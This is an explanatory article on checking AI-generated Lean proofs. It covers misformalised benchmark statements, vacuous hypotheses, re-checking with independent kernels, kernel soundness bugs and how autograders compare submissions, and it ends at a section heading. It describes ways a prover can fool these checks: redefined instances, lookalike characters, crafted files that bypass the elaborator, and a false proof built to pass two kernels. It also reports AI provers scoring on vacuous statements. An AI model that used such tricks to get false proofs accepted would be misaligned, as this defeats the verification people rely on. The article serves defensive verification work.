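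It is safer to cite the theorem in a second file that imports the first:

```
example : 1 + 0 = 0 := foo
```

Rute's instance is `local`, so the plus sign has its usual meaning here, and Lean rejects the line because `foo` proves something else. Without `local`, the import would include the new instance and Lean would accept the line. The statement therefore has to come from a file that imports nothing the prover wrote, which is the idea behind automatic comparison with a challenge file.

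New notation or a new coercion (an automatic conversion from one type to another) can have the same effect as a new instance. *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds that an adversary might redefine something so deep in the chain of definitions that no referee will look there, or swap a character for a Unicode lookalike. The Lean Language Reference accounts for these possibilities by saying that the blue check marks mean only that Lean has a proof of the statement with the meaning given by the current file and its imports.

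A theorem's statement could also change by accident. In DeepSeek's false proofs, an ordinary tactic made a theorem disappear. Rute asked what would happen if the next bug instead altered the theorem's statement, inside a proof by some powerful tactic that people are used to not understanding.

### Pollack consistency

People who check a theorem by reading it assume that the printed formula determines the theorem. Freek Wiedijk's *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) examines this assumption. A system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly parse the formulas it prints, according to the definition Kubota quoted on a mailing list for theorem-prover users. Kubota added that Wiedijk had examined HOL Light, Isabelle and other systems, and had pushed HOL Light's parser and printer quite hard.

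Rute's theorem shows how the property can fail. In a file that imports `foo`, Lean prints the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. If Lean reads that text back in, it attaches the ordinary instance and produces a different, false statement. But in the original file the round trip works, because Lean attaches the multiplication instance again, so the test is only useful in a clean file.

Even if a statement survives a round trip of printing and parsing in a clean file, the printed text may not mean what it appears to mean. A system that swapped True and False when printing, and swapped them back when parsing, would pass every time. The test can show that the printed text corresponds to the stored statement, but a reader still has to know what the symbols stand for.

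HOL Zero, a small prover built for reliability, prints just enough type information to make its formulas unambiguous. This is harder in Lean because users can extend the syntax. According to *Future work and open issues*, a chapter on external checkers, a checker's printer can't reproduce a user's notation without Lean's machinery for macros, which would greatly enlarge the code that people have to trust. Metamath Zero instead drops the printer and trusts the parser, but a Lean file can modify Lean's parser while Lean is reading it. According to the Lean Language Reference, some external checkers compromise by printing terms in a raw form that ignores the source file's notation. This form is unpleasant to read, though perhaps tolerable for a single theorem statement.

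### Hypotheses that cannot be true

A proof of a misformalised statement can pass the checker without any tricks. In the miniF2F problem mathd_algebra_275, (⁴√11)^(3x−3) = 1/5 and the goal is to find (⁴√11)^(6x+2), which is 121/25. The Lean version writes the fourth root of 11 as `(11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)`. Only the 11 is marked as a real number, so Lean treats the 1 and the 4 as natural numbers, whose division rounds down. The exponent is therefore 0, the "fourth root" is 1, and the hypothesis becomes 1 = 1/5.

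Anything follows from a false hypothesis, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous. The tactic `norm_num at h`, which simplifies the numbers in the hypothesis, proves it in one step. In *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), a discussion of DeepSeek's own benchmark, Thomas Zhu reported that the DeepSeek and Kimina teams had both missed the fault. Kimina's prover hadn't solved the problem, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved it with `exfalso`, the tactic that replaces the goal with `False`. The company Harmonic had already corrected the statement in its own copy of miniF2F.

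An early version of the CombiBench problem imosl_2011_c6 had a subtler contradiction. The problem, from the shortlist for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an infinite periodic word in two letters whose minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ. The formalisation expressed minimality by requiring that no N′ < N be a period of the word. This included N′ = 0, which is a period of every word because shifting a word by 0 leaves it unchanged. So no word satisfied the hypotheses, and a short `exfalso` proof finished the problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) uses the problem as its example of vacuous hypotheses. CombiBench has since corrected the formalisation, and adding 0 < N′ would be enough.

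ProverBench, the collection of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover, contains many faults of this kind. One problem concerns a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The Lean file begins like this:

```
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)
axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3
```

Because T is a variable, the axiom means that every such function takes the value 3 at (1, 0). The zero function doesn't, so Eric Wieser could derive `False` in one line. Alex Meiburg estimated that about a third of the files used `axiom`. Zhu found that some of these axioms came from multi-part problems, where the file uses part (a) as an axiom to state part (b). Sabbir Rahman asked why part (a) wasn't simply a hypothesis.

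A check against a list of permitted axioms would reject any proof that cites `T10`. It wouldn't reject the proofs of mathd_algebra_275 or imosl_2011_c6, because their contradictions are in the hypotheses, which Lean doesn't count as axioms.

### How small slips change a statement

Lean requires a function to return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns values where ordinary mathematics has none. This is convenient for library authors but misleads most other people. Each claim in the last column looks correct on paper but is false in Lean.

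| Cause | What Lean does | A claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction of natural numbers | 2 − 3 = 0 | a − b + b = a (try a = 2, b = 3) |
| Division of natural numbers | 1 / 4 = 0 | 4 · (1 / 4) = 1 |
| Division by zero | 1 / 0 = 0 | If x / (x − 1) = 0, then x = 0 (try x = 1) |
| Square root of a negative number | √(−1) = 0 | If √x = 0, then x = 0 (try x = −1) |
| Missing condition | Natural numbers include 0 | n + 1 ≤ 2n (try n = 0) |

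A problem in the FormalMath benchmark compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive integers a and b. In ordinary arithmetic, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …} and M is the same set without the 1, so M is contained in N. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction gives 0 instead of a negative result, so b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4. N then starts at 5 and lacks the 2 that is in M, so the Lean statement is false and no prover can prove it.

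The same mistake can make a problem impossible or trivial, depending on where it occurs. Another FormalMath problem assumes that, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d summed over all divisors d of n give 2ⁿ, but its Lean version also includes n = 0. In Mathlib, 0 has no divisors, so the assumption becomes 0 = 1 when n = 0, and the theorem is vacuous.

ProverBench contains a false statement about the product of k² + 1 for k from 1 to p − 1, where p is prime. In the source, this product is 4 mod p if p ≡ 3 (mod 4) and 0 mod p if p ≡ 1 (mod 4). The Lean version replaces the second condition with "otherwise", which also covers p = 2, and Niels Voss used that case to prove `False`. The Lean version also omits the last factor, because `range (p - 1)` runs from 0 to p − 2. For p = 7, this makes the remainder 2 instead of 4.

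A typo can also go unnoticed in Lean. Voss found a ProverBench theorem whose hypothesis is that some z equals xᵐ + yⁿ, and whose conclusion is that 4kxy − 1 does not divide z. The z in the hypothesis exists only there, so by default Lean treats the z in the conclusion as a new variable that can be anything, without a warning. If every other variable is 1 and z is 3, the theorem becomes the false claim that 3 does not divide 3. Zhu advised everyone to turn off this feature, `autoImplicit`, when a language model writes the statements, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the same.

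Spotting some faults requires knowledge of the library. One miniF2F problem assumes that the cube root of r plus its reciprocal is 3 and asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. Mathlib defines real powers to fit with complex numbers, so for negative r, `r ^ (1/3)` is half the cube root of |r|. Some negative r therefore satisfies the hypothesis but not the conclusion. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) formally proved this counterexample in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*.

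### True statements that are too easy

A statement can be true and have consistent hypotheses but still be the wrong one. In Problem 6 of the 1981 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants must find f(4, 1981) for a function f defined by a recursion. The miniF2F version requires only a proof of a formula that gives f(4, y + 1) from f(4, y), which is one step in the solution. The two faulty PutnamBench statements that reduced DeepSeek's count of solved problems by two were also much too easy.

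Someone can at least compare the formal statement of a competition problem with a published solution, but an open problem has no solution to compare with. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Harmonic's system Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124, one of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the misformalisation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

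Wrong statements can also make a problem harder. Deming Xu, a user in the ProverBench discussion, couldn't get DeepSeek's model to prove a miniF2F equation with nested fractions. On paper, one assumes that the denominators aren't zero. In Lean, the equation still makes sense when a denominator is zero, so the proof has to deal with those cases separately.

### How common are wrong statements?

Ospanov and colleagues read all 488 problems in miniF2F. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 statements in all, using programs that look for typical faults. The programs produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate. The table also includes two tests of AI translators.

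| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ospanov and colleagues | 488 miniF2F problems | People compared formal and informal statements | Mismatches in more than half; 16 unprovable |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Herald's translations of 244 miniF2F test problems | Lean experts judged the first translation that compiled | 62.7% correct |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Kimina's translations of the same problems | As above | 90.6% correct |
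| Ammanamanchi and colleagues | 5,560 FormalMath statements | Automatic checkers | 141 certified faults |
| Ammanamanchi and colleagues | 325 ProverBench statements | Automatic checkers | 208 certified faults |

These numbers measure different things. "More than half" includes problems whose informal text omits an answer that the Lean statement supplies, a mismatch that doesn't make either version false. A stricter count for miniF2F includes only the 81 problems that Ospanov and colleagues classed as excessively simplified and the 16 unprovable ones, about a fifth of the benchmark.

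The 4,833 findings can't be read as an error rate, because most are warnings about patterns such as an unprotected division, many of which are harmless, and the same problem may appear in several versions of a benchmark. The certified faults are more reliable, but the checkers certify only what they can prove, so they miss most statements that are merely too easy. ProverBench's figure is so high because its axioms produced 199 findings.

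The results for AI translators depend heavily on who judges them. An automated judge based on language models accepted 97.5% of Herald's translations, while experts accepted 62.7%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Herald had 128 attempts at each problem and the experts read only the first one that compiled. With a single attempt per problem, the experts accepted 55.3% and the automated judge 49.6%. The judge therefore made errors in both directions rather than simply being too lenient, and it had more chances to accept a bad translation when there were many to choose from.

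Ospanov and colleagues also tested the whole process, from an informal problem to a finished proof. With Kimina's translator and the prover Goedel-V2, 77.5% of the test problems ended in a proof that Lean accepted. When the judges gave no credit for oversimplified problems, the figure fell to 49.2%.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a benchmark score. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 unprovable statements, DeepSeek's 7B model solved 3 of them, having solved none before. When Ospanov and colleagues restored the difficulty of 81 oversimplified miniF2F problems, the number the same model solved fell from 66 to 44. These effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality.

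### Testing a statement before trusting a proof of it

Many formal statements have the form "for every x, if H(x) then C(x)". It is worth trying to prove two other things about such a statement:

- H(x) is false for every x. Then the theorem is vacuous.
- For some x, H(x) is true and C(x) is false. Then the theorem is false.

`norm_num` does the first for mathd_algebra_275, and p = 2 does the second for the theorem about primes. Rute pointed out that DeepSeek had used tests of this kind to filter AI-written statements for its first prover. That makes the state of DeepSeek's ProverBench rather surprising.

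If both attempts fail, the statement may be fine or the proofs may be hard to find. An example that satisfies all the hypotheses rules out a vacuous theorem. For imosl_2011_c6 with n = 1, the repeating word aabaab… should work, because its minimal period is 3, which is greater than 2. Anyone who tried to prove this in Lean would have got stuck at N′ = 0 and found the mistake.

Running automatic checkers is a first step that takes little effort. Those built by Ammanamanchi and colleagues look for risky operations. For a division, for instance, they try to prove from the hypotheses that the denominator isn't zero, and issue a warning if they can't. Language models can look for mismatches in meaning, but they raise many false alarms. On a set of 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but about three quarters of its alarms were false. Newer models probably do better.

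None of this catches a true statement that is too easy. Having someone write the formal statement independently of the prover helps with that. Rute wanted such a reference statement to be tested extensively and, ideally, inspected by a person as a full term with nothing hidden. The prover then can't choose a convenient version, though the reference can still contain an honest mistake. Having two people formalise the problem separately would reveal some of these mistakes. Proving their two versions equivalent may be weak evidence, because any two theorems that both have proofs are logically equivalent, even if one is about primes and the other about triangles. The equivalence is informative only if its proof translates directly between the two versions without relying on a solution of the problem.

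Definitions need tests of their own. *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) recommends the method of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a large project that formalised a theorem by Peter Scholze in Lean. The project's members proved small theorems about each important definition, much as programmers write unit tests. Ideally, only the intended object satisfies all of these theorems. An AI can supply the proofs, since the kernel checks them and a person need only read the theorem statements. The addition defined in Rute's two-line file would have immediately failed the test that n + 0 = n for every n.

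Somebody still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Rute proposed putting these into a template project with every proof replaced by `sorry`, so that the reader doesn't have to search through the whole development. Reading them would have been quick for the strong prime number theorem, which an AI system called Gauss had formalised, because the statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib. Tyler Josephson, whose group was preparing to formalise results from the sciences, expected to have many more custom definitions and a less precise literature to compare them with.

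Expert reading is the best of these methods, but it isn't enough on its own. Two teams of specialists missed the problem with the exponent in mathd_algebra_275, which one line of Lean would have exposed. It makes sense to run the automatic tests first, so that experts can concentrate on questions of meaning.

### What no kernel can settle

A kernel could check a proof that two formal statements are equivalent, but no kernel has access to the English sentence they are meant to translate, so using five kernels instead of one would not catch a mistranslation.

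The English statement may itself be wrong. According to one ProverBench problem, for any real number α, infinitely many fractions p/q with positive p and q lie within 1/q² of α. Voss noted that this is false for α = −2, because every positive fraction is more than 2 away. A faithful translation would therefore be unprovable, so someone has to decide whether to keep the mistake or state what the author presumably meant.

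A problem does not always have a single right translation. Joseph Myers, who formalises olympiad problems, adds a hypothesis that the denominator isn't zero when a division occurs in the assumptions. When the division occurs in the conclusion, the solver has to prove that condition. Myers allows leaving the condition out in both cases if it is obvious enough. Ospanov and colleagues published their corrected miniF2F in two versions. One gives the solver the answer to prove, while the other makes the solver find the answer too if the original problem asked contestants to find it. DeepSeek's 7B model scored 68.1% on the first version's test problems and 64.4% on the second's.

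## What does checking the proof again with another kernel add?

Checking a proof a second time helps if Lean recorded the theorem without a proper kernel check, and a separately written kernel can also catch soundness bugs in Lean's own. In July and August 2026, people working with AI models found several such bugs. One false proof passed both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, the main alternative. A second check doesn't help if the theorem's statement is wrong.

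### Replaying a file through Lean's own kernel

The re-checker lean4checker works on the .olean file that a build leaves behind. For the file containing `four`, the theorem that 2 + 2 = 4, the replay goes like this:

1. lean4checker loads the modules that the file imports.
2. It reads the file's own declarations, among them the statement of `four` and its proof term, `@Eq.refl Nat (2 + 2)`.
3. It sends them to the kernel one at a time, each after the declarations it depends on.
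4. The kernel compares each proof term with its statement, as it should have done during the build. If they don't match, lean4checker reports an error.

The parser, the elaborator and the tactics have no role here, and neither do the messages from the build.

lean4checker can save time by accepting imported modules without checking them. But if Main.lean imports Basic.lean, and Basic.lean contains a false lemma that never went through the kernel, running lean4checker on Main.lean alone finds nothing wrong. With the `--fresh` option, lean4checker starts from an empty environment and replays the imports too, down to the definition of the natural numbers, so it checks the false lemma.

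According to the Lean Language Reference, replay catches two kinds of fault. One is a bug in how Lean manages the kernel's state, for instance while it processes proofs in parallel or imports a file. Such a bug might put a theorem in the .olean file that the kernel would reject if it checked it against the right environment. The other is code that deliberately adds an unchecked theorem. An axiom report on such a theorem can show nothing wrong, but the kernel rejects the bogus proof term during replay.

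The reference recommends running lean4checker in every project's automated tests, which takes only one extra setting in the standard Lean action for GitHub.

DeepSeek's false proofs still passed, because step 2 found no theorem to send to the kernel. lean4checker also accepts a theorem that depends on `sorryAx`. Jason Rute wanted lean4checker included in a public comparison of checking tools to show how much it leaves unchecked.

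An attacker could also supply a malformed .olean file. This is a known weakness, and exporting the proof as text avoids it. Since lean4checker uses Lean's own kernel, a false proof that got through because of a soundness bug will usually get through again.

### Exporting the proof as text

A stronger method is to take the proof out of Lean altogether:

1. A program called lean4export loads the compiled module and writes its declarations, with everything they depend on, to a text file.
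2. A separate checker parses this file and builds its own copy of every term.
3. The checker's kernel checks all the declarations, beginning with the most basic definitions.

In the text file, every part of every expression has a numbered entry, and entries refer to one another by number. Much simplified, the `2 + 2` in `four` looks like this:

```
1: the function Nat.add
2: the number 2
3: apply entry 1 to entry 2
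4: apply entry 3 to entry 2
```

The two 2s share an entry, which saves space when a large term occurs many times, but the files are still long. James Hanson counted 572 lines in the export of `Nat.add_succ`, including the definitions it needs, even though it is a basic fact about addition that Lean proves by `rfl`. All of Mathlib takes 112 million lines and 5.9 GB, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*.

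An export file contains only data, so reading it cannot run any code the prover wrote, whereas an .olean file can contain compiled code. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), a blog post by Max and Thomas, describes an export file as "a narrow, inert channel" between the attacker and the person checking.

lean4export itself has to read the .olean file, and a malicious proof might tamper with lean4export during the build. This would gain the attacker less than one might think, because the second kernel checks whatever comes out. Without a bug in that kernel, the attacker could at most omit the theorem or substitute a different one. Somebody therefore still has to look for the theorem by name in the exported file and compare its statement with the intended one.

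If the checker's parser misreads an entry, the kernel may check a different theorem from the one in the file. Snir Broshi, who was considering writing a checker, made this point in the discussion that Breitner opened with *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026).

### nanoda and Lean4Lean

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, without using Lean's own proof-checking code. It checks the exported proof and can also print the axioms the proof uses, so one run can replace both the replay and the axiom audit. The name of the option for accepting every axiom begins with `unsafe`.

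Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a kernel written in Lean. The paper *Lean4Lean* (2024) argues that ordinary testing is a poor way to find soundness bugs. They are rare, and they tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of, so no test covers them. A second implementation may treat such a case differently even if neither programmer thought about it.

The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes Lean4Lean as derived directly from the official C++ kernel and "not really an independent implementation". This is fairer than the paper's description of it as an independent reimplementation, since Lean4Lean shared the bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

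Lean4Lean instead defines the rules of Lean's logic inside Lean and aims to prove that its checker accepts only what those rules allow. This proof was still incomplete in September 2026. According to Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, one of the last missing parts was inductive types, especially nested ones, which is where the Collatz bug occurred.

A finished proof would show that the program follows the rules, but people would still have to believe that the rules themselves are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Inconsistent rules are a much smaller worry, since none of the bugs described here came from the rules.

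### How the Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers

Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, launched the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026, a public website that runs many kernels on the same exported proofs. By February it listed five checkers, and writing tests for it had uncovered faults in nanoda and Lean4Lean. By late November it had 36 entries, some written in COBOL, Fortran, TeX and x86 assembly.

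The Arena measures how many false proofs a checker rejects and how many valid ones it accepts. A checker that rejected every proof would score perfectly on the first measure but be useless. The ranking treats accepting a false proof as worse than rejecting a valid one. A checker may also decline a test, for example because it doesn't support some feature, and the Arena doesn't count this as a mistake.

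Many of the false proofs are based on bugs that people have found. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, one comes from an error in how nanoda handled recursion. When a file defines a data type, it also supplies the rules for computing with recursive functions on that type. A kernel should work out these rules for itself and compare them with the file's. But nanoda accidentally compared the file's rules with themselves, so they always matched. A file could then define the natural numbers with a wrong rule for successors and derive False from it.

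The table shows the Lean Kernel Arena's results from late November 2026 for six of the checkers on the 97 false and 150 valid proofs.

| Checker | Language | False proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted | Time for Mathlib | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, 4.35.0 | C++ | 97 | 150 | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148 | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 97 | 143 | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB |
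| ind-models | Lean | 97 | 150 | 36.0 min | 6.0 GB |
| nano-lean | Rust | 97 | 150 | 1.1 min | 5.0 GB |
| rpylean | Python | 93 | 148 | 1.6 min | 4.4 GB |

The Arena calculates these times from the number of processor instructions, so they don't depend on the machine, but they also don't reflect any speedup from running on several processors at once.

Checking Mathlib with nanoda takes less than half as long as with the official kernel. Bailey attributes this to nanoda doing only one job and being able to manage memory more simply. Running time is therefore a weak reason to skip an external check of an important result. A small proof takes very little time to check by itself, but the checker also has to process every library definition and lemma the proof depends on.

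Of the 36 entries, 15 reject all 97 false proofs. Another 12 decline some but accept none, and the remaining 9 accept at least one. One of the fastest entries, rpylean, accepts four.

A perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because the tests cover only mistakes that people have already thought of. The Arena had 49 false proofs around June 2026 and nearly twice as many by November. The test for the Collatz bug, for instance, was created after the bug was discovered. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* reports that the current official kernel rejects the test's proof, while version 4.28.0 accepts it.

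The list also has fewer independent checkers than entries. Two entries, kefir and kefir-wasm, are the same program compiled in different ways, and sonanoda, on an earlier list, was a modified copy of nanoda.

Kernels can also reject valid proofs. Lean4Lean rejects seven, including a test called `navier-stokes-euler`, which is presumably the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI announced in September. The official kernel and nanoda both accept it. Someone who ran only Lean4Lean might have concluded that OpenAI's proof was wrong. When kernels disagree, a person has to find out which one is wrong.

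The Arena sets no correct answer for another 30 tests. Lean's logic has no complete written specification, and Breitner wrote that a checker's author has little guidance besides the official kernel. Some differences between checkers are harmless. For example, nanoda once accepted declarations labelled as theorems whose statements were not propositions. Nobody could prove False that way, but the official kernel rejects such declarations, so Bailey added the check to make nanoda agree with it.

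### Two kernel bugs in one week

Patrick Hulin found the first of the July bugs with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on July 22, 2026. A declaration must not contain free variables, which are variables that nothing in the declaration introduces. The kernel enforced this rule for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, which are definitions whose contents later proofs cannot unfold.

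A malicious metaprogram could use the bug to prove False, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect people who exported the proof and checked it in a separate process, as the autograder comparator does.

The second bug, the one behind Ramana Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, was more serious because it survived the export. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original author, later described the case in a postmortem, of which skybrian published long extracts. Together with the release notes, it gives this order of events:

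- Around July 21, Bailey's nanoda received a fix for an unrelated bug that Jeremy Chen had reported.
- On July 22, Lean 4.32.1 fixed Hulin's bug.
- On July 25, Kumar published the Collatz file, which passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.
- On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug, Breitner reviewed the fix, and Lean 4.32.2 came out.

The faulty check concerned inductive types, which are data types defined by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a tree can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because `Tree` occurs inside another type, `List Tree`. To process it, the kernel replaces `List Tree` with an auxiliary type that it generates.

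A list type might also take a tag as an argument that nothing in the list uses. This is called a phantom parameter. The auxiliary type leaves it out, and the kernel checked only the auxiliary type, so it never checked the tag. A file could use an expression that broke the typing rules as the tag, then use the resulting data type to prove False.

Ordinary Lean code cannot do this, because the elaborator, which was stricter than the kernel on this point, checks the tag before the kernel receives the definition. Kumar's file bypassed the elaborator and sent the definition straight to the kernel. Thomas noted that Lean reports an error when someone writes the same definition as normal source code.

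According to Max and Thomas's post, Kumar used the file in launching a company that relies on Candle, a formally verified proof checker that Kumar co-authored. The file was not a serious attempt to deceive mathematicians, and anyone who reviewed it, including Anthropic's model Claude, could see that it was a cheat.

The Lean Language Reference confirms that the bug also affected users of comparator. nanoda did not have this bug, so it is puzzling at first that it accepted Kumar's file.

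### How one proof passed two kernels

To get past two kernels, an attacker needs a false proof that both accept. If the kernels have different bugs, writing a false proof for each bug and putting both in one file wouldn't work, because each kernel would reject the proof written for the other's bug.

Lean's bug made this fairly easy because it made the kernel skip part of the definition. nanoda did check that part, so the attacker had to put something there that nanoda would wrongly accept. A projection, which is an expression that takes one field out of a data structure, includes the name of the structure's type, and a bug in the older nanoda left this name unverified. Kumar's file had a faulty projection in the part that Lean's kernel skipped, and the older nanoda accepted it.

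Kumar believed it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug became public just before the file appeared, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Breitner suggested that the two discoveries came close together because models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written in response, points out that the proof had been double-checked with nanoda and that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

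An up-to-date copy of the second kernel, nanoda, would have rejected the file when Kumar published it, even though Lean's own kernel accepted it. nanoda had been fixed a few days earlier, and Lean's fix came three days after publication. The postmortem recommends keeping both kernels current, which is good advice because an attacker can read the public bug reports for each.

### Do different kernels have different bugs?

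Lean's developers fixed more kernel bugs in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists a bug in how the kernel handled universe levels, which also survived the export, and recommends nanoda as a protection. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which the company's internal models had helped find. All three require deliberately constructed input, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026), so a mathematician writing ordinary Lean would not run into them.

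| Bug in the official kernel | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters (July) | Did not have it | Had it |
| Equality results that depend on order (August) | Rejected both false proofs | No result reported |
| Failure to recognise a proposition (August) | Accepted the false proof | Believed not to have it |
| Overflowing memory counter (August) | Did not have it | Presumably exposed, since it runs on Lean's runtime |

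The second bug in the table is strange because each of the kernel's individual steps was correct. The kernel's test for whether two terms are equal by definition never accepts unequal terms but sometimes rejects equal ones. It might find that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to find that a equals c.

To save work, the kernel put terms it had found equal into groups. Once a, b and c were in one group, it also treated a and c as equal, so the result of a comparison depended on which comparisons it had made earlier. A crafted file exploited this to create a recursion rule that didn't match its own type, and derived False. An OpenAI agent produced two such proofs, and nanoda rejected both. The developers have since changed the kernel so that it stores each result only for the two terms compared.

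nanoda did share the third bug. In Lean, any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal, so a proof must not carry data that one can extract again. Otherwise somebody could make one proof that contains 0 and another that contains 1, and conclude that 0 = 1. The kernel therefore has to recognise which types are propositions before it allows an extraction. When it could not finish working this out, it answered "not a proposition" where it should have stopped with an error. The Lean Language Reference reports that nanoda accepted the resulting proof of False, too.

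This is the stronger objection to relying on a second kernel. Kumar's file needed two bugs that happened to fit, but here one mistake was enough for both programs. Their developers probably took the same shortcut because they had to solve the same awkward problem without a full specification. Thomas would like Lean's logic to have a mathematical definition that is independent of what the kernel accepts. This would help developers avoid such mistakes, though two people can also misread a specification in the same way.

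A separate kernel can also avoid bugs in the software that Lean's kernel depends on, such as the memory bug. Lean's runtime counts how many references to an object exist, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a file could make this counter overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory. nanoda is written in Rust and doesn't use that runtime, so it doesn't have this bug. Similarly, a kernel that doesn't use the arithmetic library GMP isn't affected by GMP's bugs.

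An up-to-date nanoda would have stopped three of the four bugs in the table. Four cases are too few to estimate how often a second kernel helps, and they come from people who were looking for bugs in Lean's kernel. A model trained against both kernels at once would search for false proofs that both accept.

Running several kernels also helps when nobody is attacking. According to slides by Lean (2026), a disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. This only helps if people compare the results and investigate any disagreements, as Hanson did with nanoda's treatment of theorems.

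Max has bet Thomas $256 that, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will pass comparator and then withstand at least 48 hours of expert discussion before somebody finds the flaw. Thomas still expects more soundness bugs, and doesn't count on having enough different kernels to stop every false proof. Thomas relies more on loading an exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and examining it in many ways. One test, which exposes the Collatz file, is to turn each definition back into source code and see whether Lean still accepts it.

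Breitner's lean-inductive-models, listed in the Arena as ind-models, translates inductive types into simpler constructions and checks the translations. Handling inductive types is the most error-prone part of the kernel, and this approach needs to repeat less of the official kernel's complicated treatment of them. It caught both of the OpenAI agent's false proofs.

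## How does an autograder decide that a submission proves the set theorem?

An autograder accepts a submission if it contains a theorem with the required name, its statement exactly matches the one in a trusted challenge file, and a kernel accepts its proof without any forbidden axioms. Checking the proof with extra kernels isn't enough on its own, because kernels have no record of which theorem was set.

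Three tools for checking Lean submissions are mentioned most often. Rob Lewis wrote an autograder for students' homework. GasStationManager wrote SafeVerify to check AI-generated proofs and programs. Henrik Böving developed comparator, the official tool, at the Lean FRO.

### The common procedure

Suppose the challenge file sets the theorem `four` and leaves its proof open, and the submission supplies one:

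```
-- challenge file
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := sorry

-- submission
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by rfl
```

An autograder then does roughly the following:

1. Compile the challenge file and keep the result where the submission cannot change it.
2. Compile the submission separately, ideally in a sandbox, which limits the files that running code can alter.
3. Look for `four` by name in the compiled submission. If it is missing, reject.
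4. Compare the full type of `four` in the two files, hidden arguments included, along with every definition that the type uses. If anything differs, reject.
5. Send the proof and whatever it depends on through a kernel. If the kernel reports an error, reject.
6. Collect the axioms behind the proof. If any of them is not on the permitted list, reject.
7. Accept.

None of these steps depends on editor messages or warnings, so a bug that loses an error message doesn't help a submission pass. The order of steps 4 to 6 varies, with SafeVerify running the kernel first and comparator running it last.

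The table follows the tools' documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

| Step | Lewis's autograder | SafeVerify | comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Instructor's file with marked exercises | Compiled file with `sorry` in place of proofs | Challenge file and a list of theorem names |
| Build | Own run, then a second one in a sandbox | Left to the user | In a sandbox |
| Find the theorem | By name | By name and kind (theorem or definition) | By name |
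| Compare | Types, up to definitional equality | Types, and the definitions in the challenge file | Types and all definitions they use, literally |
| Replay | Lean's kernel, through comparator | Lean's kernel, submitted file only | One or more kernels, imports included |
| Axioms | Those of core Lean, adjustable for each exercise | The three standard ones, unless the user edits the script | Those the user lists |

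Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* gives an example of why an instructor might change which axioms students may use. Students have to derive the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false, from the rule that a double negation cancels out. If `Classical.choice` were allowed, they could cite the law from the library and ignore the rule, so the exercise forbids that axiom. For grading an AI, it is safer to list the permitted axioms.

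According to the same page, Lewis's tool no longer relies on its own run of a submission and now uses comparator to confirm each verdict.

### The vanishing theorem, graded

Kim Morrison ran Lewis's autograder on `f`, the shortened version of DeepSeek's false proofs. On Lean 4.9.0, the autograder stopped at step 3 with "Declaration not found in submission". On Lean 4.15.0, the theorem exists and its type matches the challenge, so the autograder went on to check the proof and reported "Proof contains sorry".

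The first attempt at this demonstration didn't reproduce the bug. Zhu noticed that the file said `Type` instead of `Type _`, and without the underscore there is no stray universe level. The test had appeared to succeed because the autograder reported a `sorry`.

SafeVerify has a matching message for each case. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* lists "declaration not found in submission" and "uses disallowed axioms" among the possible failures.

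### When the submission changes the meaning

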